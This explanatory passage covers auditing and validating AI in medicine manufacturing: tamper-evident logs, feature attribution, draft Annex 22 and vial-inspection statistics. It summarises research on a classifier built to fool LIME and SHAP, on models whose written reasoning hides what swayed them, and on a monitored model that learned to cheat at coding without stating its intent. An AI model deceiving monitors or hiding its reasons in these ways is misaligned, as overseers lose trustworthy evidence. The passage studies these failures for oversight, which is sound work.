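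Policy checkability needs more explanation, because a rule can have three outcomes. The record may show that the run complied, that it violated the rule, or that nobody can tell. Suppose the plant applies four rules to the run:

- The agent must use the procedure version in force.
- Any "critical" class on file must trigger a notice to the regulator.
- A quality officer must approve the class.
- The approver must not be the investigator.

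An auditor can decide the first two rules from the log, but not the other two, because the log records that someone approved the class without recording who. Nian and colleagues prove that if every entry that could help decide a rule lacks a field the rule needs, the rule is undecidable however many events the log contains. Adding a field for the approver's name would make both rules decidable and raise fidelity to 1.

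A run counts as auditable if the main metrics all reach thresholds that the firm sets in advance. Detection latency, chain depth and verification cost have no threshold because they describe how burdensome the audit is. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and a number alone is a poor guide. In the example, coverage is 0.9, but the missing action is the one an investigator would most want to see. The agent's first answer was "critical", and without that action, "major" looks like its settled view.

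The scores also depend on the firm's own list of relevant actions. A firm that leaves archive searches off the list will get a higher coverage score even though its log is worse. The firm also needs a count of the actions that took place from a source other than the log under test, such as the gateway.

The policy test works only for rules that software can check from recorded fields. It can't check whether "major" was a reasonable class for a pressure loss in a sterile filling room, because that takes judgement, and the framework leaves how to assess such judgements as an open problem. A run could therefore score perfectly on every metric even if it put a dangerous deviation in the wrong class.

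### Protecting the log from later changes

All of these scores are worthless if someone can rewrite the log unnoticed. The framework has four levels of protection:

- **Level 0:** nothing reveals a change.
- **Level 1:** the system only appends entries, so nobody can delete or reorder them, but no cryptography protects their content.
- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** digital signatures also let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it.

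A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, which works like a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same string, while a change of one character gives a completely different one. Finding a second text with the same string is practically impossible for a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256. A hash chain uses this property as follows:

1. The system writes entry 1 and stores its hash.
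2. It writes entry 2, joins the text to the hash of entry 1, and stores the hash of the combination. Each later entry follows the same pattern: hash(n) = SHA-256(entry n + hash(n − 1)).
3. To verify the log, an auditor recomputes every hash from the start and compares it with the stored one.
4. If someone has changed "critical" to "major" in entry 7, the recomputed hash of entry 7 no longer matches the stored one.
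5. If the forger replaces that hash too, entry 8 fails, because its hash depended on the old one. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every hash from entry 7 to the end.

An administrator with full access to the log can alter an entry and recompute the later hashes in seconds, so a hash chain alone offers little protection against the firm's own staff. A signature helps only if the administrator cannot reach the private key that produced it, since a forger would need that key too. A firm can also deposit the latest hash somewhere it cannot alter, such as with an outside timestamping service. This would also expose the removal of entries from the end of the log, which verification otherwise misses because the remaining links are intact.

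Hashing protects an entry only after the system computes the hash. It cannot correct a false entry or supply a missing one. A firm cannot repair an old log this way either, because signing last year's table today would show only that nobody has changed it since the signing.

### How fast and how well a guarded log works

One objection to this kind of record is that it slows the agent down. Yu lists reduced performance as the drawback of the design's audit trail. Nian and colleagues reply with measurements from *AEGIS*, by Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), two of whom also worked on the auditability framework. AEGIS is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It extracts all the text in a proposed tool call, scans it for 22 suspicious patterns, applies the firm's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It records every decision in a signed hash chain, which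 puts it at level 3.

In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. An LLM typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a user wouldn't notice the delay. AEGIS raised six false alarms on 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues compiled from known techniques.

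These results show that checking calls before execution can be fast, but they are weaker evidence of how much time recording the calls adds. Yuan and colleagues list extraction, a round trip to the server, classification and policy evaluation as part of the timing, but do not mention signing or hashing. The test ran on a local installation, so it excludes the delay of reaching a distant server. The median also does not measure the delay for calls that wait for a person, which can take up to five minutes before they time out.

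The 1.2% false-alarm rate may not hold in a medicine plant either. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. A search for deviations in "filling room 2 or filling room 3" has the same form. Even at 1.2%, an agent that makes 40 calls per case would trigger at least one false alarm in more than a third of cases, if the calls are independent. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools, which would reduce the number of alarms, but the plant would have to justify and document those exceptions too.

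More importantly, the test did not measure whether an auditor could reconstruct a case from the log. AEGIS checks for attacks and policy breaches, and a well-formed instruction to file a dangerous deviation as "minor" is neither. Its log records the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain of delegation, so it only partly meets the condition on responsibility. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet completed an audit of a single deployed system under all five conditions, and that all their evidence comes from their own tools and open-source software.

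Their other evidence is more indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They infer that projects with such gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but the evidence is about security rather than auditability, and raw counts from automated scanners should be read with care. They ran a later version of the same scanner on another project, the assistant OpenClaw, and it classed 615 of its 680 findings as probable false positives.

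The researchers also tested a technique for identifying which agent wrote which passage when the log is gone. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's text that someone with the key can later detect. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text units correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identities, accuracy in identifying the agent fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods tested. For a regulated firm, the technique is a last resort because it can help show who wrote a sentence but cannot supply a missing approval.

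### What feature attribution measures

Even a complete log does not explain why the agent's inputs led to its output. Two kinds of methods are meant to help with this: feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the result, and written reasoning, which the model produces itself.

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It relies on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Here the members are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. The share of feature *i* is

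φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs over every group of features that excludes *i* (including the empty group), |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the model's expected output if it knows only the features in S. The second bracket measures how much the output changes when feature *i* joins the group. The first bracket weights that change so that every order in which the features could join counts equally.

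Take a simple model that estimates the probability that a deviation is serious from two features, the size of the pressure drop and the type of room. With neither feature known, the average estimate is 0.10. With only the pressure drop known it is 0.30, with only the room it is 0.40, and with both it is 0.90. There are two orders in which the features can join, so each has a weight of one half:

- Pressure drop: ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.35
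- Room: ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.45

The shares add up to 0.80, the full difference between 0.10 and 0.90. The method's main attraction is that it leaves no part of that difference unassigned.

But the shares don't show how the features work together. In this model, the pressure drop alone adds 0.20, the room alone adds 0.30, and having both adds another 0.30. The formula splits that joint effect equally between them. A second model that added 0.35 for the pressure drop and 0.45 for the room, with no joint effect, would produce the same shares for this case. The two models' outputs would differ in other cases. If only the pressure drop is known, for example, the first gives 0.30 and the second 0.45. An auditor who saw only the shares could not tell which model the plant was running.

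Twenty features form about a million groups, so software usually approximates the sum or uses the structure of a particular type of model to simplify the calculation. The method must also fill in the features it treats as unknown, often with values from other cases. This can create combinations that never occur in the plant, and the shares then depend partly on how the model responds to them.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), explains a model's decision in a single case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. Because the alterations are random, two runs can give different explanations of the same decision, so a firm that files the explanation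 as evidence should also keep the random seed and settings.

Under Section 8 of draft Annex 22, a firm that tests a model for a critical application should record which features of the test data contributed to each classification or decision. Where applicable, it should use techniques such as SHAP or LIME, or visual tools such as heat maps. Before approving the test results, the firm should also review these features to make sure that the model relies on relevant ones.

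This is useful for a model that inspects vials. If the heat map for rejected vials highlights a scratch in the holder instead of particles in the liquid, the test team has found a fault that the accuracy figures could have hidden. But Section 8 applies to testing and does not require an attribution for every case in routine use. Its phrase about right reasons also sets a standard that feature attribution cannot meet, as the two models with identical shares show. Feature attribution is also of little help with an LLM agent, whose "features" are thousands of words from documents it chose itself.

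### Whether explanations give the real reasons

Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation by arranging situations in which they already know something about what drives the output.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier to deceive these two feature attribution methods. It based its decisions about real people on race, but switched to a harmless rule when it recognised the artificial inputs that the methods generate. The explanations then pointed largely to the harmless feature. A reputable supplier would not build such a classifier, but the experiment shows that these methods describe a model's behaviour on artificial cases, which may differ from its behaviour on real ones. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved more generally that, for reasonably flexible models, methods such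 as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

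The same thing could easily happen with deviations. An operator might end her report with "probably minor", and the agent might adopt that suggestion but cite only the procedure in its written reasoning. The reviewer would read a proper justification and have no sign that the operator's remark had determined the classification.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without planted hints by asking whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. The 0.04% is far more reassuring than the same model's 25% in the hint test, but the two experiments measure different things, and neither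 figure is a general rate of unfaithful reasoning. Newer models have replaced all of these, so a firm would have to test the version it uses.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of a model's stated reason with its underlying computation. The researchers traced which internal components of Claude 3.5 Haiku were active when it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This kind of tracing is still a research technique. The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a plant cannot rely on it for routine investigations.

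Explanations can still help people find a fault, even if they don't fully account for its cause. In their LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves stood on snow, and it learned to detect snow. Of 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing examples of its predictions, but only 3 did after also seeing the explanations.

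Similar evidence exists for written reasoning. The research organisation METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that hint tests are too easy, since a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR used hints that required several steps of work, the models nearly always wrote out at least some of that work. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a monitoring model caught many more cases of cheating on programming tasks when it could read the other model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they trained the model being monitored to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. A firm that scores an agent on how acceptable its explanations look could lose the evidence of misbehaviour it wanted from them.

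Human explanations are an imperfect standard too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes experiments in which people confidently misidentified what had influenced their choices. A quality officer's written rationale may also leave out a passing remark that swayed her, but an investigator can at least question her about her reasons.

An investigator can run a model's case again with one thing changed, which isn't possible with a person. If the agent returns "minor" in 18 of 20 runs with the operator's aside and in 6 of 20 without it, the aside affected the result, whatever the written reasoning contains. The same test works for a retrieved document. It requires the original inputs, the settings and the same version of the model, so it depends on a good log. If a vendor hosts the model and retires that version, the investigator can no longer run the test, which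 is a reason to agree on access in the contract.

On this evidence, a plant should keep the agent's written reasoning but label it as output. Investigators can use it to decide what to examine, but they should not treat it as proof that a decision was made for the right reasons.

### What full logging costs

Logs are usually easier to store than to read. If one run of the deviation agent involves 15,000 words of retrieved text, queries and reasoning, its log takes up about 100 kilobytes, and the logs from 1,000 runs a year would fit on any laptop. At 250 words a minute, reading one log takes an hour and reading a year's logs takes 1,000 hours. Observed provenance that captures every data flow on a platform produces far more data, and Singh and colleagues warn of its extreme size and complexity. For documents that its archive already keeps under version control, a plant can store a reference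 and a hash instead of a copy, which reduces the volume without losing evidence.

Privacy is harder to deal with. An agent that searches old deviations and complaints will retrieve operators' names and perhaps patients' medical details, and a full log will keep another copy of them for years. Singh and colleagues point out that provenance data may itself be sensitive and carry its own legal duties. EU data protection law requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need, and gives people a right to erasure. That right has an exception for data that the law obliges a firm to keep. The exception should cover a batch record, but it is less clear that it covers every complaint an agent opened and found irrelevant.

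Hash chains worsen the conflict because deleting an entry breaks the chain. One solution is to keep personal data in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. The firm can then erase the data without breaking the chain. The hash has to include a secret random value, since otherwise anyone could hash a list of employees' names and look for a match. Erasure still removes evidence, though, because the auditor can verify that something was there but can no longer read it. Nian and colleagues mention redaction, encryption and restricted access as possible remedies, but acknowledge that they have not shown which would leave a record good enough for an audit.

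The last problem is records that nobody reads, which the framework's metrics do not detect. Detection latency, for example, measures how soon a violation becomes *determinable* from the log, so a violation that could be found within a second scores well even if nobody reads the log for two years. Singh and colleagues add that even people who want to read such records may be unable to interpret them, because regulators, engineers and affected members of the public need different levels of detail.

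Plants can let software do most of this reading. It can check every log against rules about approvals, versions and missing fields, and send a person any violations or cases it can't decide. Other problems appear only across many cases. In Ojewale and colleagues' clinical scenario, reviewers couldn't tell from any single note that doctors had stopped editing the assistant's drafts, but they could tell from a monthly count of unedited drafts. People can then read the full logs for a random sample of cases and for cases that later go wrong. The random sample matters because the rules cover only the problems someone anticipated. For example, a search that missed the most important old deviation would not break any of them.

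## Testing a model before use, and whether generative AI should be excluded

Logs let a plant find an AI tool's mistakes after they happen, while draft Annex 22, an addition on AI to the EU's manufacturing guide, mostly covers what the plant should do before using a model. EU inspectors wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside the EU. The PIC/S version, *Annex 22*, is only six pages long.

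The draft covers models that learned from data and that a plant uses in critical applications, meaning those with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The model must be static, meaning its parameters don't change during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Models that keep learning and models whose output can vary should not be used in critical applications. The draft also excludes generative AI and LLMs from these applications by name. A plant can still use them for non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

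The glossary does not define "direct impact", although much depends on what it means. A camera that accepts or rejects vials clearly has a direct impact. The deviation classifier is less clear. Its answer influences how closely anyone investigates a batch, but if a quality officer makes the final decision, the firm could argue that the model's own impact is indirect, and would have a strong incentive to do so if it wanted to use an LLM.

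A plant may test a model less if people review its outputs, but it must put the model through the full test procedure if the model replaces the reviewer.

### From intended use to test data

Visual inspection is a good example because whether a vial has a defect is a physical fact. The plant must check every vial in the injectable batch for particles, cracks, missing stoppers and similar defects. *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection* (Gassenbauer, 2025) reports that visible particles accounted for 33% of the FDA's recall notices for sterile injectables between 2017 and 2021. In a 2023 survey of 172 manufacturing sites, about half still inspected by eye, and about 57% planned to move to automated inspection. Suppose the plant wants to replace its inspectors with a camera and a neural network trained on images of vials.

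Preparation for testing starts with a description of the model's intended use, which covers the task, the data the model will receive, all common and rare variations in those data, and any inputs likely to mislead it. For the camera, this includes fill volumes, glass suppliers, kinds of defect, and harmless oddities such as air bubbles, which can look like particles. An expert in the process is responsible for the description, and the plant must approve it before acceptance testing begins.

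The plant then divides the inputs into subgroups, for instance by production line or by type and severity of defect. A consultant's account in Pharmaceutical Online describes what can happen without this step. A European firm used an AI tool to propose a risk class for each deviation, and the quality team approved the proposals one by one. A periodic review then found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When words such as "sterile" were missing, the tool gave a low score, even to some deviations that should have been high-risk. Testing the tool separately for each site would have exposed the problem before anyone relied on it there.

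The test data should represent the whole intended use and include every subgroup. The plant needs a reliable way to verify the labels, such as laboratory tests or independent judgements by several experts, and must justify any case it leaves out. The draft advises against generating test data artificially. This could be awkward for visual inspection, because real defects are rare and plants routinely make defective vials on purpose, for instance by adding a glass particle. The draft does not specify whether a handmade defect counts as generated data.

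Nobody should have used the test data to develop or train the model. The plant can either collect the data after training or set them aside beforehand. If it sets them aside, the developers must never have had access to them, an audit trail must record who opened or changed them, and no copies may exist elsewhere. A vial that appeared in the training images should not normally appear in the final test, even in a new photograph. The plant must also record how many times it has used the test set.

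Finally, the plant approves a test plan that contains the metrics, the pass marks and a script. It has to investigate any failure to meet the criteria, document any departure from the plan, and keep the test data and, where relevant, the vials.

### What counts as passing

The draft lists several possible metrics, and the choice matters. Suppose the test set has 300 defective vials and 2,700 good ones, and the model rejects 297 of the defective vials and 54 of the good ones.

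- Sensitivity, the share of defective vials it rejects, is 297/300 = 99%.
- Specificity, the share of good vials it accepts, is 2,646/2,700 = 98%.
- Accuracy, the share of all vials it gets right, is 2,943/3,000 = 98.1%.
- Precision, the share of rejected vials that are defective, is 297/351 = 85%.

Accuracy is the least useful of these. If one vial in 200 is defective in routine production, a model that accepts every vial is 99.5% accurate. Precision also differs between the test and the production line. In a batch of 20,000 vials with 100 defective ones, the tested model would reject about 99 defective vials and 398 good ones, so its precision would fall to 20%. A plant that wants to protect patients should set its main pass mark on sensitivity and use specificity to limit waste.

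The draft's "No decrease" rule also requires the acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the plant must know how well that process performs. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, observes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people whose work they want to automate.

### How well people inspect vials

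Visual inspection is an exception because the industry has measured it for decades. Gassenbauer notes that the EU guide's Annex 1 on sterile medicines already requires automated inspection to perform at least as well as manual inspection.

Human inspectors miss many small particles. The US Pharmacopeia's non-binding chapter 1790 on visual inspection gives approximate detection rates for a single particle in a 10 ml vial of clear liquid under good light. Inspectors almost never see a particle of 50 micrometres. They find about 40% of particles at 100 micrometres, around 70% at 150, and typically more than 90% at 200 and above.

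The usual way to measure such a baseline comes from a 1980 paper by Knapp and Kushner. Several inspectors repeatedly examine the same set of coded vials without knowing which are defective. The vials they reject in at least 70% of inspections form the "reject zone". The machine then inspects the same vials repeatedly, and its average rejection rate in that zone must be at least as high as the inspectors' average.

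A machine can have a higher average rejection rate than people and still miss dangerous defects more often. Suppose the zone contains three vials, which people reject in 70%, 85% and 100% of inspections, an average of 85%. A machine that rejects them in 100%, 100% and 60% of runs averages about 87% and passes. But it accepts the third vial in 40% of runs, while people always rejected it. If that vial has a crack that lets bacteria in, patients are worse off. The draft allows different criteria for different subgroups but does not state whether "no decrease" applies to each one, so it is safer to assume that it does.

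Tests may also overstate how well inspectors perform in routine production. A test set contains many defects, while production contains few, and people search less well for things they rarely find. In a laboratory experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people looking for targets in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The experiment did not involve vials, so those numbers do not apply directly. If inspectors behave similarly, though, a baseline from a test set could exclude a machine that would do better than they do in production.

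The "no decrease" rule only compares a machine with people, so meeting it does not guarantee safety. A machine that misses half of all 100-micrometre particles would satisfy the rule because people miss more. How much harm this does is uncertain, since Gassenbauer describes the evidence on how visible particles affect patients as inconclusive.

### How many defective vials a test needs

The draft requires the test set and each subgroup to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no number, though a short calculation can provide one.

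Suppose the model's true miss rate is p, and the test vials are independent of one another. The probability that it catches all n defective vials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the model misses none of 50 defective vials in a test, the plant can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 5.8%. To lower that limit to 1%, the plant needs a test with no misses among 299 defective vials (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up). The limit after a test with no misses is roughly 3 divided by the number of defective vials.

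| Defective vials tested | Misses | Upper limit of the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

These numbers apply to each subgroup separately. If the plant wants a 1% limit for each of six types of defect, it needs 6 × 299 = 1,794 defective vials. Photographing ten vials 30 times each would not replace testing 299 different vials, because photographs of the same vial are not independent.

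The test must be stricter for defects that people detect more reliably. If inspectors find 90% of large particles, the plant can show that the machine is at least as good by testing it on 29 vials with this defect, provided it misses none. People hardly ever overlook missing stoppers, so that test would need hundreds of defective vials. The inspectors' own detection rate is also uncertain. If they find 45 of 50 defective vials, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

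The plant has to record how often it uses a test set, because a model that misses defects can get a perfect result by chance if developers test enough versions. A model with a true miss rate of 5% has an 8% chance of catching all 50 defective vials in a test. If developers try 20 such versions, and the versions' errors are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will catch all 50.

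Testing a model on deviations is much harder than testing it on vials. If a plant has five critical deviations a year, it would take 60 years to collect 299. The plant could pool cases from other sites, but the packaging example shows how sites can differ. A firm may therefore not have enough cases to show that its classifier rarely misses a critical deviation, whether the classifier is a small, deterministic model or an LLM.

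### Thresholds, changes and drift

A model can leave uncertain cases to a human inspector. Under the draft, the plant should set an appropriate confidence threshold and consider having the model return "undecided" if its score is very low. Manual inspection takes roughly ten seconds per vial, so a batch of 20,000 vials takes about 56 hours. If the model returns 1% of the vials as undecided, the inspector needs about half an hour, and at 20% the inspector needs about 11 hours.

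The draft does not state how to count undecided cases in the test results. If the plant ignores them, it can improve the model's sensitivity just by raising the threshold, so it should report the undecided rate next to the error rate. It should also check that the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the cases scored 0.95 turn out to be right. The draft does not mention calibration, although many models are overconfident.

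Once the model has passed, the plant must put it under change control, together with the surrounding system and process. If the plant buys vials from a new supplier, it must assess whether the different glass requires a retest, and justify any decision not to retest. It must also guard against unauthorised changes to the model.

Monitoring continues in routine use. The plant watches the model's performance, which could suffer if a lamp dims, and checks whether the inputs still resemble those in the description of intended use. A gradual departure from those inputs is called drift. Performance is harder to monitor than drift because nobody knows which accepted vials were defective. Annex 1 partly solves this for sterile products by requiring staff to test automated inspection equipment with known defects before start-up and at regular intervals during the batch. Staff could test a deviation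 classifier the same way, using old cases where experts have already agreed on the class.

### What determinism guarantees

Requiring deterministic output has advantages. A model that rejected an image in the test will reject the same image later, and an investigator can rerun a disputed case. But repeatable output may still be wrong. A classifier that labelled every deviation "minor" would be deterministic, yet it would mislabel every serious deviation. Determinism also does not make a model intelligible. The neural network behind the camera may have millions of parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a rejection from them.

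A fully deterministic model can still reject a vial on one pass and accept it on the next, because the particle moves and the light varies slightly between photographs. The risk to the patient depends on how often the model accepts a defective vial, and measuring that rate requires a test with enough vials.

LLMs are inherently less changeable than the draft implies. An LLM's parameters stay the same until someone retrains or replaces the model, so a plant that keeps one version has a static model. Most of the variation in its output comes from a setting that controls how the software picks each token (a word or part of a word). The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, but an operator can make it always pick the most probable token instead.

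Even with random choice switched off, a model can produce different outputs from the same prompt. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. That order can depend on how many requests the server is handling at once. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then changes too. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It sent the same prompt to a large open model 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different texts. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that server load no longer affected the order, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

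A plant that runs its own LLM can get repeatable output if it accepts slower responses. The rounding problem matters much more for a five-page investigation report than for the deviation classifier, which returns one of three words. For the classifier, it matters only in near-ties between two classes, and a sensible threshold would send those cases to a person anyway.

The draft presents its exclusion of generative AI as a consequence of requiring models to be static and deterministic. But a frozen LLM with repeatable output would meet both requirements and still be excluded, so the exclusion needs a better justification than determinism.

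### Where an LLM would struggle with the rest of the procedure

Drapeau gives better reasons. He points out that pharmaceutical firms already validate processes that vary, such as potency tests on living cells, by setting limits on the variation and monitoring it. He thinks the real difficulty is with the draft's other controls, several of which rely on assumptions about the model that a firm using an LLM may be unable to establish.

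One is the independence of test data. Developers train an LLM on an enormous collection of text that the plant cannot inspect. If that text included something close to the test cases, the test measures recall instead of judgement. Drapeau concludes that independence is unprovable, which goes too far for a plant's own deviations. The draft accepts test data that the firm captures after training has finished, and a confidential report from last month cannot have been in the training data of a model finished last year. But using only new cases makes the shortage of cases worse, because a plant with five critical deviations a year would have only a handful of new ones before the vendor replaced the model.

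Confidence scores are another problem, because the probability an LLM assigns to its next word measures how likely that word is in context, not whether the statement is true. An LLM can assign high probability to every word of an invented fact, so a confidence threshold would not stop it. This is less of a problem if the model outputs a single class, because the plant could then check how often the model was right at each confidence level. It would need the vendor to disclose the probabilities and, again, enough cases.

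Change control fails if the plant does not control the model. A vendor can change the parameters, the hidden instructions that precede each request, or the safety filters on its own schedule. Drapeau calls a change-control trigger that nobody can observe a hope. This, however, is an objection to hosted models rather than to LLMs. A plant that runs an open model on its own server can store the parameter file with its hash and detect any alteration, while a simple classifier that a vendor hosts and updates without notice would have the same defect as a hosted LLM. (The explanations an LLM gives for its answers are a weak point in both cases.)

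Another difficulty arises at the start of the procedure, in listing the inputs a model will encounter. The camera photographs vials in a fixed position under controlled light, so an expert can list most of the variations, but an operator can write anything in a deviation report, and nobody can list all the rare cases. Output can be open-ended too. Sensitivity and specificity are meaningful when a model classifies deviations as "minor, major or critical", but there is no comparable measure for a drafted specification or root-cause analysis, which can be mostly right but wrong in one decisive sentence. Drapeau similarly argues that determining the probable root cause of a deviation would need far stronger evidence than retrieving and summarising related old deviations, even with the same model and records.

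An LLM that runs in a fixed version on the plant's own server and assigns one of a few classes has much in common with models that the draft would allow. An LLM that writes specifications has little in common with them, and the draft's procedure could not test it. A blanket exclusion treats both alike, but an inspector can apply it quickly, because establishing that a model is an LLM is far easier than judging whether its confidence scores are calibrated.

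### Industry's case and the inspectors' doubts

The consultation on the draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency's notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). The agency's inspectors' working group is responsible for the text. At the meeting, industry associations asked for more flexibility, including the possible use of generative AI in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. EMA replied that it was listening and had no position on the points raised.

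Industry wants regulators to match their oversight of a model to what it is used for and how much harm an error could do. Gillian Buckley of PhRMA, the trade association of large US drug makers, made this argument to O'Connell (2026) in *Is Your AI Model Trustworthy And Credible In GMP Processes?* She added that not every update to a model needs the same documentation and review. Her example is a model that monitors a bioreactor, a vessel in which living cells produce a drug. It combines scientific equations with machine learning to detect when a batch is starting to go wrong and suggest corrections, such as a change in nutrients. The firm can compare the model's predictions with results over many batches.

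This is a strong case for judging by use, because each batch produces new evidence within days or weeks. But part of the comparison is weak, because once staff follow the model's advice, nobody sees what would have happened without it, and the firm compares the actual result with the model's own forecast of a worse one. A model that exaggerated the danger would appear to save batches that were never at risk. To check this, the firm would have to run some batches without the model's advice. Buckley also says machine-learning models generally start from a strong baseline of trust because their outputs are reproducible and generalise. But the test has to establish whether a model generalises, and the deviation tool at the packaging site did not generalise.

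The FDA has already moved towards judging AI models by how they are used. Its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in regulatory decisions about medicines proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined purpose. The evidence needed depends on how much the model contributes to a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. One example is a camera that checks the fill level in vials of an injectable medicine while the firm continues to test a sample by other means. Under this approach, an independent check reduces the evidence a firm needs, whatever kind of model it uses.

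European inspectors are considering a similar change. In May 2026 Brendan Cuddy, who chairs their working group, said the drafters were examining whether the text could focus on a model's impact and how to reduce its risks, rather than on whether it is deterministic or probabilistic (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). Many commenters had also asked for a section on training data and bias. The draft has detailed requirements for test data but very few for training data.

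EMA held a workshop on these issues on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day. The questions EMA put to the experts, listed on its *Good manufacturing practice* page for the event, are the clearest public record of the inspectors' concerns. Many are about guardrails, which are controls around a model that block or flag bad output. EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent or detect invented data and wrong recommendations, what should happen when they fail, and how they can stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked about uses where a fault is hard to detect but serious for patients, and about guardrails that run on infrastructure outside the manufacturer's control.

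EMA went further in two of its questions, asking whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough, and whether the effort could become so great that a firm should not use generative AI for the task at all. A risk-based rule could therefore still prohibit some uses. The deviation classifier shows why the inspectors might want such a ban, since its software checks let a dangerous deviation through if the model labels it "minor".

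The workshop's open day probably gave the drafters more arguments for relaxing the exclusion than for keeping it. EMA had invited academics and other regulators as well as industry experts, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from three industry bodies to introduce all six topics. EMA expected a report to follow. Drapeau infers from the workshop that EMA is seriously reconsidering the exclusion, though he makes clear that this is his own reading. His reading is reasonable, but EMA could also be collecting evidence to defend the exclusion.

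Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026, so its exclusion of generative AI from critical applications is not yet in force and may change before it is. For a plant planning such an application, a static image classifier is the safer investment, because the draft would permit it and so would any likely relaxation. A plant can collect evidence about an LLM at little risk by running it alongside the existing process without using its answers.

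### Approving changes in advance

The ban on models that learn during use is easier to defend than the ban on LLMs. If a model changes every day, last month's test was run on a different model from the one now in use. The model could also reinforce its own mistakes. If the vial camera treated every accepted vial as a good example, each missed defect would train it to accept similar ones.

But a model that never changes cannot benefit from new data. For medical devices, the FDA allows planned updates through a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. With a plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance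 for AI devices in December 2024.

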